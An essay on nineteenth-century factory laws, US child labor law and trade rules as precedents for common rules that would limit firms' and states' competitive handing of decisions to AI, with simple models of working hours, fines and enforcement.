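# Labor standards, factory laws and trade rules as precedents for limiting competitive delegation to AI

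## Why can an employer or a state not hold back alone?

Labor standards are rules about how employers may use labor, such as how long a working day may last, how old a child must be to start work, and which materials a factory may handle. Since the nineteenth century, governments have written such rules into factory laws, international conventions and trade rules. Their main purpose is to protect workers, but they can also help employers. An employer who wants to drop a practice often cannot afford to while rivals continue it, and a law that binds every rival removes that obstacle.

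A mill owner might want to cut the working day from ten hours to eight at the same daily pay. The mill's cloth would then cost more to make than cloth from the mill across the river, and merchants would move their orders there. If all the mills shortened the day together, the merchants would have no cheaper mill to buy from.

Hansard's *bill 55 second reading*, the parliamentary record for 14 June 1864, describes a formal petition in which some British manufacturers deplored the employment of very young children, which they blamed for ignorance, stunted growth and consumption. They saw no way to end it by agreement among themselves, because "a portion only of the employers could be brought to consent", so they asked for an official commission to look for a remedy.

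They lacked a common rule, meaning a restriction that binds all competitors at once, so that none loses business by obeying it. A holdout is a firm or state that stays outside such a rule and gains trade from those inside it. The restricted practice can also move to places, firms or kinds of work that the rule does not cover, which is called leakage. States face the mill owner's problem on a larger scale. If a parliament shortens the working day in its own mills, orders may move to mills abroad, though how far trade actually lowers labor standards is an empirical question.

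### Keeping people in charge of decisions

Something similar may now be happening with decisions. Suppose an insurer wants trained staff to settle every disputed claim, while its rivals let AI systems settle them in seconds at a fraction of the cost. The insurer's premiums rise above its rivals' and customers leave. Its managers then either hand over the decisions too or let the business shrink. Competitive delegation means handing decisions to AI because rivals do, even when a firm or state would prefer that people keep making them.

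Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) treat this pressure as one part of a larger argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, the need for people weakens, and so does their influence over economies, states and culture. Kulveit and colleagues call this slow loss of influence gradual disempowerment.

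Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, and a firm can copy a trained system far more cheaply than it can train a person. Firms that keep strict human oversight would therefore probably be at a significant disadvantage to competitors that don't, and might not survive. The same reasoning applies to states that rely on people for defense, economic development or regulation while other states do not. This forecast is based on what AI may become able to do, not on measurements of firms in a market, and it can be disputed.

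Disempowerment could happen without much notice. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes an accumulation of small steps, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that each handover can look reasonable and stay well controlled even though the handovers together disempower people. Many of the harms, such as the loss of dignity in work, have no price, so market forces do little to check them.

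AI that obeys its owner would not solve the problem, because the owners would still lack an agreement with one another. Much research on AI safety aims at intent alignment, the property of an AI system that tries to do what its user or developer wants. Paul Christiano defined it in nearly those words on the podcast AXRP (2021). But the insurer in the example loses customers because its rivals' systems do what the rivals' managers ask, quickly and cheaply. Dependable obedience may even speed up delegation, since fear of a misbehaving system is one reason to keep people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues make the general point that society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system meets its own specification.

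### A market of four firms

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) models working hours with simple arithmetic to show how the trap works and what could end it. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes imagined a fifteen-hour week within a century. Output per hour in the United States rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, yet annual hours per worker fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000. Dasdan looks for part of the explanation in competition for market share.

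In the model, new technology raises what a worker can make in an hour. Each firm can then restrain, by shortening the day and making as much as before, or expand, by keeping the old day and making more. Workers get the same total pay either way. Buyers spend a constant sum on the product, and firms share that sum in proportion to their output. A firm with longer hours also spends more on energy and running its equipment.

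In an example of this model, four equal firms share total revenue of 100 and use a technology that raises output per hour by a quarter. A firm that restrains cuts its ten-hour day to eight and makes 1 unit. A firm that expands works all ten hours, makes 1.25 units and pays 2 more in running costs. Every firm pays 8 to run its first eight hours whichever it chooses, so that cost doesn't affect the comparison.

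| Firms that expand | Each restraining firm earns | Each expanding firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | – |
| One | 23.5 | 27.4 |
| Two | 22.2 | 25.8 |
| Three | 21.1 | 24.3 |
| All four | – | 23.0 |

If all four firms restrain, each earns 25. If one expands while the others restrain, it makes 1.25 of the 4.25 units on the market, which brings in 29.4, and it keeps 27.4 after the extra running cost. If all four expand, each again gets a quarter of the revenue but pays the extra cost, so each earns 23. A firm that restrains while the other three expand earns only 21.1.

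A firm therefore earns more by expanding, whatever the others do. But when all four expand, each earns 23 instead of the 25 it could have had, and their workers lose two hours of leisure a day. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Explaining the problem to the managers changes nothing, because none of them has made a mistake.

The result depends on the numbers. If the longer day cost an extra 5 instead of 2, a lone breaker would end up with 24.4, less than the 25 it gave up. Each firm would then earn more by holding back, whatever its rivals did, and nobody would need a law. The need for a law therefore depends a good deal on how large the unrestrained firm's advantage is. For AI, that remains uncertain. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) lists among its research questions how much efficiency firms would give up if people had to make the final decisions. If the gap in output were larger than a quarter,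 the temptation to abandon restraint would be stronger.

### Fines, holdouts and repeated dealing

The obvious remedy is a fine. A firm gains most from breaking the limit when all the others obey it, and that gain is 2.4, the difference between 27.4 and 25. An expected fine above 2.4 therefore removes the temptation in every row of the table. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, the fine has to be about 24, which is nearly all the revenue of a firm that obeys. If they catch half of all breaches, a fine of 5 is enough. A legislature unwilling to impose ruinous fines must therefore pay for inspectors or choose a limit where breaches are hard to hide.

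The law may not reach every firm. Suppose one of the four firms is across a border and expands, while the law holds the other three to the short day. Those three earn 23.5 each, which is less than the 25 they would earn if the law covered all four but more than the 23 they would earn with no law, so they have reason to tolerate one holdout. With two holdouts, the remaining two firms earn 22.2 each and would do better without the law. A government might still think the shorter day for their workers justifies the law, but the employers themselves would no longer benefit from it.

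The holdout earns 27.4, more than a firm in any other position, so each firm would most like a rule that binds all the others but not itself. This makes agreements hard to start as well as to keep, because a firm or state that expects the others to go ahead has a motive not to join.

The same arithmetic applies to four countries selling in one world market as to the four firms, except that no world government collects the fine. Countries have to enforce a limit on one another themselves, as do firms that make a private pact without a law behind it. Firms that compete year after year may keep to a limit because they expect that if one breaks it, the others will stop holding back too.

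Dasdan gives an exact condition for the simplest pact of this kind, in which all restrain until they detect a breach and then all expand for good. The pact holds when

(T − R) / (R − P) ≤ ψδ / (1 − δ).

In this example, a firm earns T = 27.4 if it alone breaks the limit, R = 25 if all firms restrain themselves, and P = 23 if all expand. The probability that the others detect a breach in the period when it happens is ψ (psi). The discount factor, δ (delta), is the weight a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 1 next period counts for as much as 0.9 now.

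The formula compares a firm's gain from a breach with its expected loss. A breach gains the firm T − R, or 2.4, once. If the others notice, which happens with probability ψ, the firm loses R − P, or 2, in every later period. With δ at 0.9, those losses are equivalent to losing 18 today, because δ/(1 − δ) is 9. The expected loss is therefore 18ψ, and the firm complies if this is at least 2.4. That requires ψ to be at least about 0.13, which means detecting roughly one breach in seven or eight.

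The required detection rate depends heavily on the assumptions. If a firm gives next year's profit half the weight of this year's, δ/(1 − δ) falls to 1, and the pact fails even if every breach is detected. A firm close to bankruptcy may well discount future profit that heavily. Dasdan's illustration has ten firms, a productivity gain of one half, and running costs of one-fifth of revenue at the old hours, compared with two-fifths in the four-firm market. At δ = 0.9, those ten firms would have to detect about 60% of breaches. The condition also assumes that no firm raises a false alarm, and Dasdan has no measurements of δ or ψ for any real industry.

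*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas 2026) presents a model of AI and jobs that gives less reason for optimism about voluntary pacts. Workers who lose their jobs to AI spend less, so every firm in the sector sells less. The firm that automates keeps the whole saving in wages but bears only its own share of the lost sales. In a market of four firms, its rivals bear three-quarters of the loss. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for the firms as a group. In one illustration, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and other income replaces 30% of the pay they lose. With a very large number of competitors, firms automate at twice the rate that would maximize their joint profit. The gap between the two rates widens as AI becomes more productive.

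Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement among the firms would enforce itself, and they recommend a tax on automation. But the firms in their model choose only once, so no one can punish a breach later. An agreement has a better chance of holding when firms deal with each other repeatedly and can detect breaches, as the condition for the four firms shows. They also study lost wages and sales, which is not quite the same as lost control over decisions, since a bank could let AI approve its loans without dismissing anyone.

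### What the arithmetic leaves out

The proof-checking program Lean has verified each numbered result of the working-hours model, so any doubts concern its assumptions. Revenue stays at 100 however much the firms produce, whereas real buyers may spend more or less in total when prices fall. All firms gain equally in productivity, but a firm that gained much more than its rivals might prefer competing on hours to a shared limit. Pay also stays the same, although employers who must shorten the day may try to cut wages.

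The model's most serious omission is the effect on buyers. When all four firms expand, buyers get 5 units for the money that used to buy 4, so the price falls by a fifth. To them, an agreement to hold back looks much like a cartel. Dasdan therefore claims a loss only for the firms and workers in the model, not for society as a whole. A law that keeps people in charge of decisions invites the same complaint, because customers lose the quicker and cheaper service they would have had from AI.

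Workers may not want the shorter day either. Dasdan cites the economist Edward Prescott, who argued that Americans work longer hours because lower taxes let them keep more of what they earn. On that view, workers are not stuck with hours they don't want, and a limit merely stops them from doing what they prefer. Dasdan disagrees because the hours people work often differ from the hours they say they want. A model that takes the value of leisure as given cannot be used to determine which view is right.

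Past attempts at common rules can supply some of what the model assumes, and four things about each attempt matter most. The first is who wanted the rule. Employers may seek a law because they want to stop a practice and cannot do it alone, or because the law will hurt a competitor more than it hurts them, and either way they are likely to talk about fair competition. The second is whether anyone outside the business could see a breach, since the chance of detection determines how large the fine must be and whether a private pact can last. The third is who stayed outside the rule, and whether its members could bear the trade they lost to those holdouts. The fourth is where the practice moved. The table leaves out such leakage because its four firms make one product in one kind of workplace, but a mill owner who may no longer keep children at the machines can send the work to their homes.

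## How did factory laws become enforceable?

Parliament passed the first British factory law in 1802, and for most of the next thirty years mill owners could ignore it. The Health and Morals of Apprentices Act protected pauper apprentices, poor children whom parishes placed in textile mills. It left enforcement to justices of the peace, who were unpaid local magistrates. Every year the justices were to appoint two visitors with no stake in the mills, who could enter at any time and had to report their findings in writing.

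A House of Lords committee examined the Act's results in 1819. As Innes recounts in *Origins of the Factory Acts*, the justices in many counties had at first appointed visitors but later stopped. The remaining visitors seldom reported, and more and more owners failed to register their mills. Sir Robert Peel, the Act's chief promoter, was one of the few owners who still registered. Still, the Act set a precedent, because later reformers could argue that Parliament had already accepted that factory conditions were its business.

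### Four inspectors for four thousand mills

Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, counts five labor laws between 1802 and 1833 and observes that Parliament voted no money for officials to carry them out. In the *Factories Act 1833*, Parliament conceded that the visitors appointed under earlier law had failed, and that owners had evaded the law partly because no officer was specifically responsible for enforcing it. The Act therefore created four paid inspectors, who could enter a working mill by day or night, question anyone under oath, make binding regulations and try offenders themselves.

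Leonard Horner, the best known of the factory inspectors, served until 1859. According to Martin, in *Leonard Horner*, he earned £1,000 a year, from which he paid for his own travel, and he owed the post to a well-placed political friend. That was a normal way to get a government job. Cawood (2020), in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*, sees Horner's later conduct as an early example of officials putting public duty above private interest.

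Britain had some 4,000 mills, about a thousand for each inspector. An inspector who visited three every working day would have needed more than a year to see his whole share once. Inspectors could have assistants, but the Act barred them from any room used for manufacturing, where the children worked.

The limits applied to textile mills that ran on steam or water power, and they depended on age.

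| Age | Longest day | Longest week | Night work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 9 | No work, except in silk mills | – | – |
| 9 to 12 | 9 hours (10 in silk mills) | 48 hours | Banned |
| 13 to 17 | 12 hours | 69 hours | Banned |
| 18 and over | No limit | No limit | Allowed |

Night meant 8:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. The limits for children took effect in stages up to 1836. Children on the 48-hour week also had to attend school for two hours a day.

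An employer who broke the 1833 Act faced a fine of £1 to £20, or less if the breach was neither wilful nor grossly negligent. A court could impose only one fine a day for any one kind of offense, so an owner who overworked fifty children in a day risked no more than one who overworked a single child. Marx quotes a mill owner who valued ten extra minutes of work a day at £1,000 a year, or a little more than £3 a day over some 300 working days. Even the maximum fine would have deterred such an owner only if inspectors caught him at least about one day in six.

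Fines stayed low in later decades too. An 1862 extract in The National Archives' *Reports of Inspectors of Factories* lists Mary Jones, who had employed three young persons after six in the evening at a mill near Bridgend in Wales. She paid a £1 fine and £1 in costs, and two cases ended with payment of costs alone. Marx quotes an inspector's view that many owners "calculate upon the chance of not being found out" and expect to profit even if they are.

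### How old is this child?

An inspector who found a small child at a machine still had to prove the child's age. England did not require parents to register births until 1837. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) describes parents instead offering baptismal certificates of doubtful value and pages from family Bibles, often with altered dates. Some parents did not know their child's age, and others had reason to lie. Once the law restricted younger children, mills wanted those old enough to work a full day, whose pay had reportedly risen from 2s. 2d. to 4s. 8d. a week. A parent caught taking part in the offense could be fined 20 shillings, about a month of that higher wage.

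To test a child's age, the Act required a surgeon or physician to examine the child and certify that it had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old. But cow-doctors and dentists signed certificates too, and many qualified surgeons depended on the goodwill of mill owners and workers for their practice. Families sent an older child to the doctor and a younger one into the mill with the certificate. In Glasgow, a boy went from doctor to doctor collecting certificates, which he sold for a shilling or two each.

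Rickards, the first inspector for the Manchester district, responded by accepting certificates only from surgeons he had chosen. The Home Secretary objected at first but gave way, and the other inspectors copied the system. Rickards also advised his surgeons to keep duplicates of the certificates and compare them with the children at work.

Hours were harder to check than ages. Horner told a Commons select committee in 1840 that competition among manufacturers helped to stop illegal night work but did nothing for overworked children, because "the lights in the window will discover the one but not the other." A rival could see from the street that a mill was lit at nine in the evening and complain, but he could not tell whether a ten-year-old had worked there for eight hours or twelve.

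The ban on night work was an externally visible rule, meaning that people outside the business could see or test for a breach. Every law-abiding competitor could therefore act as an unpaid inspector. Horner estimated, without a count, that about nine in ten mills obeyed the twelve-hour limit for young persons.

### The relay system

The remaining mills exploited a gap in the law. A young person could work only twelve hours a day, but those hours could fall anywhere between 5:30 in the morning and 8:30 in the evening. The law did not limit men's hours, but men could not run the machines without younger helpers. Owners who wanted to keep the engine going for fourteen or fifteen hours therefore gave the helpers split shifts with staggered breaks, so that enough of them were always on hand. Contemporaries called this the relay system.

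Suppose a mill runs from 6:00 in the morning to 7:30 in the evening, and the law allows each protected worker ten hours, as it did from 1848. A girl of fifteen works her ten hours from 6:00 to 9:00, from 10:00 to 1:00 and from 3:30 to 7:30. An inspector who finds her at work at 7:00 in the evening cannot tell whether she also worked from 1:00 to 3:30, which would bring her total to twelve and a half hours. To prove a breach, he would have to watch her all day. If he asked about a missing worker, the manager could reply that she was resting or at dinner.

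Even when employers ran relays honestly, the workers gained little. In 1850, a correspondent told Lord Ashley, who led the campaign for shorter hours in Parliament, about a mill where 335 women and young persons worked in relays. Some lived two miles away and could do nothing useful with half an hour or an hour outside the gates.

Parliament first tried to fix the law in 1844. Children now had to work either in the morning or in the afternoon, so a child who started before noon and was still there in mid-afternoon was evidence of a breach. Women came under the law for the first time, with the same twelve-hour limit as young persons. Protected workers' hours had to be counted from when the first child or young person started in the morning. As the inspectors read this clause, if one girl began at 6:00, everyone's hours counted from 6:00, so staggering shifts became pointless. But the Act also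 took away the inspectors' power to try cases, which left them dependent on local magistrates.

The clause worked until Parliament cut the daily limit for women and young persons to eleven hours in 1847 and ten in 1848. Employers could then gain more running time from relays, and the practice spread quickly when trade recovered in 1849. Horner counted 114 mills using relays in his district. Most workers seem to have wanted the shorter day. When Horner questioned more than 10,000 men in his district, about 70% favored ten hours even if it meant lower wages, although they knew he supported the law.

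Leonard Horner, a factory inspector, brought ten prosecutions before seven different benches of magistrates and won one. Many of the magistrates were mill owners. In Stockport, an inspector had rejected a plan for relays submitted by a cotton spinner named Eskrigge. Some months later, another spinner, Robinson, was charged with using the same plan. Three of the four magistrates who heard the case were cotton spinners, and Eskrigge presided. They acquitted Robinson, and Eskrigge then introduced relays in his own mill.

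Pressed by many petitions from employers, the Home Secretary advised the inspectors not to prosecute relays unless they had reason to believe that someone had actually worked longer than the law allowed. The inspector for Scotland complied, but his English colleagues refused. Owners who kept to the ten hours accused Horner of tolerating relays and told him they could not compete with mills that ran longer. In February 1850, the Court of Exchequer ruled against the inspectors. The judges could guess what Parliament had meant in 1844, but they held that the wording of the Act did not forbid relays.

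### One working day for everyone

The manager of one of the largest mills in Manchester told Horner, "If there were twenty inspectors we could defy them all" as long as relays remained legal. More inspectors would not have solved the problem, because the law made compliance depend on something an inspector could not observe on a visit.

The Act of 1850 changed what an inspector had to prove. Women and young persons could now work only between 6:00 in the morning and 6:00 in the evening, or between 7:00 and 7:00, with an hour and a half for meals. Saturday work had to stop at 2:00. The permitted period was now only as long as the permitted working hours plus meals, which left no room for split shifts. An inspector who found a woman at her loom at 7:30 in the evening had found a violation, whatever time she had started. Neighbors could also see when the workers came out.

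In return, the workers accepted a 60-hour week, with ten and a half hours on five days and seven and a half on Saturday, instead of the 58 hours set by the Ten Hours Act. Delegates of the workers' committees met at the Cotton Tree Tavern in Manchester that May and resolved to press for the full ten hours, but not to endanger the bill if they failed. Richard Oastler, a veteran of the campaign, and some others thought Ashley a traitor for accepting the compromise. Their anger is understandable, but the 58-hour week had been largely nominal in the relay mills, where a worker's ten hours might be spread over fifteen.

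The new period did not cover children, who could still legally work until 8:30 in the evening. In 1850, 257 mills were using 3,742 children to help the men after the women and young persons had gone home. Ashley tried twice to include children, but the second attempt failed by one vote because opponents suspected that he really wanted to shorten the men's day. Parliament extended the period to children in 1853, and according to Hutchins and Harrison, owners could then no longer run their mills for fifteen hours.

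Employers did not replace the protected workers with men on any large scale, even though men's hours remained unlimited. Women and girls over thirteen made up 55.9% of textile workers in 1850 and 57.0% in 1856, while the share of adult men fell from 26.5% to 25.8%.

Evasion continued, but owners who had once concealed several hours of extra work a day now had to add it a few minutes at a time. Some started the engine slightly early, stopped it slightly late and trimmed both ends of each meal break. An inspector calculated, in figures Marx reproduces, that owners could gain an hour a day and 5 hours 40 minutes a week this way, or about 27 extra working days a year. That would be nine percent more work than the law allowed. Lookouts warned of an approaching inspector, and the engine had stopped by the time he reached the room.

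### Did prosecutions succeed?

Horner's defeats suggest that the courts protected the mill owners, but historians disagree about how typical those defeats were. In 1984, A. E. Peacock published an article whose title described the prosecution of the Factory Acts between 1833 and 1855 as successful. Bartrip (1985) replied in *Success or failure*, and Peacock (1985) responded in *Factory Act Prosecutions* by asking whether the two sides shared a hidden consensus. Nardinelli (1985) joined the exchange with *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts*, which offered an explanation for the success. Later research has not settled whether magistrates applied the law impartially.

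A high conviction rate would not show how well the law worked. Inspectors chose which cases to bring, and Horner decided that prosecuting relays was useless after losing nine out of ten cases. Breaches that he could not prove, or that he expected sympathetic magistrates to excuse, never reached the court records. The rate would also count a conviction that cost the owner £2 as a success, even if the extra work had earned him more.

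### Manufacturers who asked for a law

Employers fought many of these measures. In 1855, after a dispute over fencing dangerous machinery, they formed a national association to resist new restrictions and defend members against prosecution. But some other manufacturers wanted the law extended to their own businesses.

In 1863, 26 firms that owned large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned the government's Children's Employment Commission for legislation. According to Hansard in 1864, their reason was that no "scheme of agreement" among manufacturers would end the evils of child labor in their trade. Marx, who quotes the petition in a note, took it as proof that competition leaves the individual capitalist no choice. He had a theory to defend, but the potters' own words support him on this point. Parliament brought the potteries under the factory laws in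 1864. The petitioners may also have expected the law to burden their smaller rivals more.

Marx's other example shows how a private agreement could break down. When the price of cotton rose, mill owners in Blackburn agreed to shorten hours at their mills for a fixed period, which ended around November 1871. The richer firms, which both spun and wove, used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the smaller ones. The small owners then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the cause.

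### When the competitors are states

In the United States, the problem arose between states as well as between firms, because each state made its own factory laws while goods moved freely across the country. By the late 1850s, New Jersey let minors work up to ten hours a day in factories, while Rhode Island let children aged twelve to fourteen work up to eleven. As cotton mills spread through the South in the following decades, legislators elsewhere heard warnings that stricter rules would drive mills to states where children could work longer for less pay. Southern legislatures that considered limits heard the same warning about neighboring states.

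Congress tried to remove this advantage with the Keating-Owen Act of 1916. The act barred a factory from shipping goods across state lines if, in the previous thirty days, it had employed children under fourteen, or had worked those aged fourteen or fifteen at night or for more than eight hours a day. A state could keep its lax law, but mills that employed children in these ways could no longer sell to other states. Congress did not ban child labor directly because most lawyers thought that factory conditions were a matter for the states.

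The Keating-Owen Child Labor Act was in force for nine months. Roland Dagenhart, whose two sons worked in a North Carolina cotton mill, challenged it in court, and the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four in Hammer v. Dagenhart (1918). The majority reasoned that Congress could keep harmful goods out of interstate trade, but that cloth made by children was as harmless as any other. It also rejected the argument that the law was needed to prevent unfair competition between states, holding that Congress had no power to make the states equalize their conditions of production. Congress then tried a tax on the profits of firms that used child labor, which the Court struck down in 1922, and a constitutional amendment, which too few states ratified.

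The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 brought back the shipping ban. It set a minimum wage, required extra pay for overtime, and restricted child labor. The general minimum age was sixteen, with exceptions for some lighter work from fourteen, and the minimum for hazardous jobs was eighteen. Goods made in breach of these rules could not lawfully enter interstate commerce. Inspectors still had to find out what happened inside the workplace, and the Act required employers to keep records for them. But a manufacturer with orders to fill could lose far more from blocked shipments than from a modest fine.

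Fred Darby, who ran a lumber business in Georgia, challenged the Fair Labor Standards Act after federal prosecutors charged him with underpaying his workers. In United States v. Darby (1941), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act and overruled Hammer v. Dagenhart. The justices accepted that Congress may stop businesses from using interstate trade to compete through substandard labor conditions.

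Federal law now sets minimum standards, and states still differ in what they require beyond them. Federal law does not limit the hours of sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds, so each state decides how late they may work. In 2025, Florida legislators considered letting employers schedule them overnight before a school day, but the bill did not pass. In 2023, Arkansas loosened enforcement when it stopped requiring children under sixteen to get a state work certificate, which verified a child's age before the child started work. Employers there must still obey the federal age limits.

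## Did large manufacturers back factory laws to burden smaller rivals?

The Staffordshire potters who asked for a factory law in 1863 may have wanted to protect children, to hurt their smaller rivals, or both. The economist Howard Marvel (1977) argued in *Factory Regulation* that large textile manufacturers secured the 1833 Factory Act because it would raise other mills' costs more than their own.

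The blog post *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor*, from Jane Takes On History, summarizes Marvel's argument. Large mills mostly ran on steam, while smaller mills ran on river water and relied more on children. When drought or flood stopped a water mill, its owner wanted the children to work long hours afterward to make up the lost time. Limiting those hours therefore hurt the water mills most. Marvel concluded that the Act's backers meant to raise costs at many of these smaller mills and so reduce their output.

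Marvel attributed the timing of the 1833 Act to the Reform Act of 1832, which had brought more businessmen into Parliament, including large textile manufacturers. As the blog post points out, a sudden growth of compassion is a weak explanation, because a year later Parliament passed a harsh Poor Law that tried to confine relief to workhouses. As further evidence, Marvel cited penalties that fell disproportionately on smaller mills, though he was not certain whether this was due to the large owners' influence or because small mills broke the law more often.

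### How a cost can raise profits

Suppose a steam mill makes a pound of yarn for 9 pence and a water mill makes it for 10. Buyers want more yarn than the steam mills can supply, so the price settles at 10 pence, enough to cover the water mills' costs, and the steam mill earns a penny a pound. A new law then adds a quarter of a penny to the steam mill's costs and a full penny to the water mill's. If buyers still need the water mills' yarn, the price rises to 11 pence. The steam mill now spends 9¼ pence and earns 1¾ pence a pound, three-quarters of a penny more than before the law. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

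The steam mill gains only if the price rises by more than its own costs do. If foreign mills will sell any amount of yarn at 10 pence, the price stays there and the steam mill's margin falls to three-quarters of a penny. It may gain customers from water mills that close, but foreign mills may too. An owner who fears foreign competition therefore has much less reason to want such a law.

### Which mills used the most children?

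The factory inspectors' reports support part of Marvel's account. Using figures for individual districts and factories, Nardinelli found in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) that the proportion of children in 1835 was 50% to 200% higher in water mills than in steam mills. At 50%, children would have made up about 21% of workers in water mills and 14% in steam mills. In Manchester, they made up 11%.

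But some water mills were large. Samuel Greg's firm was one of the largest cotton businesses in Britain, and its mill at Quarry Bank in Cheshire ran on water and depended heavily on children. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) examines the records of Quarry Bank and of the Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire, which were also large and technically advanced. Children under 13 made up 22% of the Strutts' workforce in 1841, well above the national average in the inspectors' reports.

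You and Tertzakian suggest that large mills could keep employing children because they could more easily pay for schools and organize the children's half-day shifts. This weakens Marvel's claim that large mills had less need of children, but it supports the idea that the law cost them less than small mills, since a school for thirty children costs much less per child than a school for three.

The wording of the *Factories Act 1833* also fits poorly with the idea that large steam-mill owners wrote it to ruin the water mills. One section provided for working time lost in the daytime through too little or too much water, which gave water mills some relief from the weakness the law was supposedly meant to exploit.

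### The large owners who fought the Acts

Many of the best-known opponents of factory legislation were large manufacturers. Toms and Shepherd (2017), in *Accounting and social conflict*, name Robert Hyde Greg of Quarry Bank, Henry and Edmund Ashworth, Hugh Hornby Birley, John Pooley and Holland Hoole. Hoole's mill ran on steam in the middle of Manchester, so Marvel's argument suggests he would have supported regulation. The Ashworths employed no children under nine, yet they too opposed it. Birley and Pooley were Anglican Tories while the others were Whigs from dissenting churches, so neither party nor religion explains their shared opposition.

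These owners had a good deal of influence over the 1833 Act. They helped bring about a new official inquiry, which the campaigners for a ten-hour day boycotted because they expected it to favor the employers. Greg gave the inquiry figures for Quarry Bank, although his family's mill at Bury was much more profitable. Edward Tufnell, one of the commissioners, then cited an anonymous mill's accounts as evidence that profits throughout the trade were low. Toms and Shepherd checked Tufnell's figures for 1829 to 1831 against Greg's private ledgers and found they matched exactly.

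The resulting Act restricted children's work but put off the ten-hour day, which the large owners feared much more. Some of them may have accepted the Act as the lesser evil. That would explain how the law could suit big manufacturers without any plan to damage small ones, and why so many of them argued against regulation in public.

The Ashworths' accounts show why they feared a shorter working week. In the mid-1840s, one of their mills earned £5,214 a year before fixed costs of about £2,502, leaving a profit of £2,712. If the working week fell from 69 hours to 60 and output fell in proportion, those earnings would drop to £4,534. With fixed costs unchanged, profit would fall to £2,032. A 13% cut in hours would therefore reduce profit by a quarter. When the brothers argued against the ten-hours bill, they put the fixed costs at £4,872, nearly twice what Toms and Shepherd found in the accounts.

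The feared collapse did not happen. Toms and Shepherd examined samples of cotton firms and found that the average return on capital was 6.6% in 1836–47 and 11.8% in 1849–60, after the ten-hour law. Trade conditions also changed, so the comparison cannot isolate the law's effect. Shorter hours had not reduced output in experiments at Preston, so output may have fallen less than the Ashworths assumed. Higher profits would also fit Marvel's mechanism, but only separate figures for large and small mills could show whether one group gained at the other's expense.

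Some manufacturers campaigned for shorter hours. John Fielden's family ran large mills at Todmorden that had long worked ten-hour days, so a ten-hour law would mainly bind his competitors. William Kenworthy belonged to a steam-powered firm in Blackburn. Both men worked in weaving districts where power looms were putting handloom weavers out of work, and Fielden had seen rioters attack machinery. They hoped a shorter day would spread employment and keep the peace. Their motives were partly self-interested, but an owner whose mills already run ten hours a day may want rivals to do the same without wanting to drive them out of business.

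### Did the 1833 Act reduce child labor?

Using the inspectors' returns, Nardinelli found that the number of children under 13 in textile factories fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838. Their share of the workforce halved, from 15.9% to 7.9%. The timing suggests that the law caused the drop, because the inspectors began to enforce it only after the 1835 count.

Children's share of the cotton workforce had already been falling, however. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills* (Galbi 1997) compares a 1788 survey of 143 water mills with an 1835 survey of 982 mills. In 1788, "children" made up two-thirds of the workforce on powered machinery; in 1835, 43% of workers were under eighteen. The 1788 survey may have defined children differently, but the share of cotton workers under eighteen also fell between 1816–19 and 1835, from 47% to 39% in Manchester and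 from 58% to 36% in Stockport.

Galbi's explanation is that the early mills could find few adults used to factory work, but the children they trained grew up to become the adult workforce. In a sample from Manchester and Stockport in 1818–19, 37% of the workers were at least twenty-one, but only 8% had started factory work at that age. Towns with more cotton mills had more of these experienced adults, and their mills employed fewer children relative to men. A limit on child labor would have cost owners there less than the owner of an isolated mill, as Marvel's argument requires. But if mills were turning to adults anyway, the law deserves less credit for the long decline in child labor.

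A gradual change in the workforce cannot easily explain why the number of younger children fell by two-fifths in three years. False ages may explain some of the fall, since an eleven-year-old certified as thirteen was no longer counted among the younger children but still worked in the mill. You and Tertzakian doubt that the Act caused a lasting fall. They looked up children from the two firms' records in the 1851 census and found that it had not recorded a third of them as workers. After correcting only the cotton figures, they estimate that 58,000 children under 13 worked in textiles in England and Wales that year.

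Their correction relies on only two firms. The industry had also grown since the 1830s, so 58,000 children in 1851 could still be a smaller share of the workforce than 56,000 in 1835. Their factory evidence starts in 1838, too late to show what happened when enforcement began. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle's figures support a real but temporary drop in children's share of the workforce. Children under 13 fell from 13.4% of cotton workers in 1835 to 4.7% in 1838, then rose to 10.4% by 1869.

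These totals do not separate small mills from large ones, so they cannot show whether the Act moved business from one group to the other. Even if it did, that would not show that anyone had planned it.

### American evidence on who gains from rules

Economists have looked for the same effect in the United States, where better data exist. Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, distinguish two ways a rule can favor some firms. Even if it is enforced equally, complying can cost some firms more than others, as when a small plant needs the same filter as a large one but has less output to spread the cost over. Officials can also enforce the rule unequally, for example by inspecting small plants more often. Marvel's argument about water power is about compliance costs, and his evidence on penalties is about enforcement.

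Bartel and Thomas studied manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978, using about 600 yearly observations. They measured the burden of workplace safety rules by the penalties inspectors imposed, and the burden of environmental rules by what firms spent on controlling pollution. They asked whether regulation affected wages and profits differently in industries with larger plants, more union members or more workers in the North and Midwest.

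All three features made the effect on wages more favorable. Going from the lowest northern share of employment to the highest, with all other variables at their averages, added 5.4% to wages. The same comparison for plant size gives about 2.8%. Workers in large plants may have gained because regulation weakened their employers' competitors.

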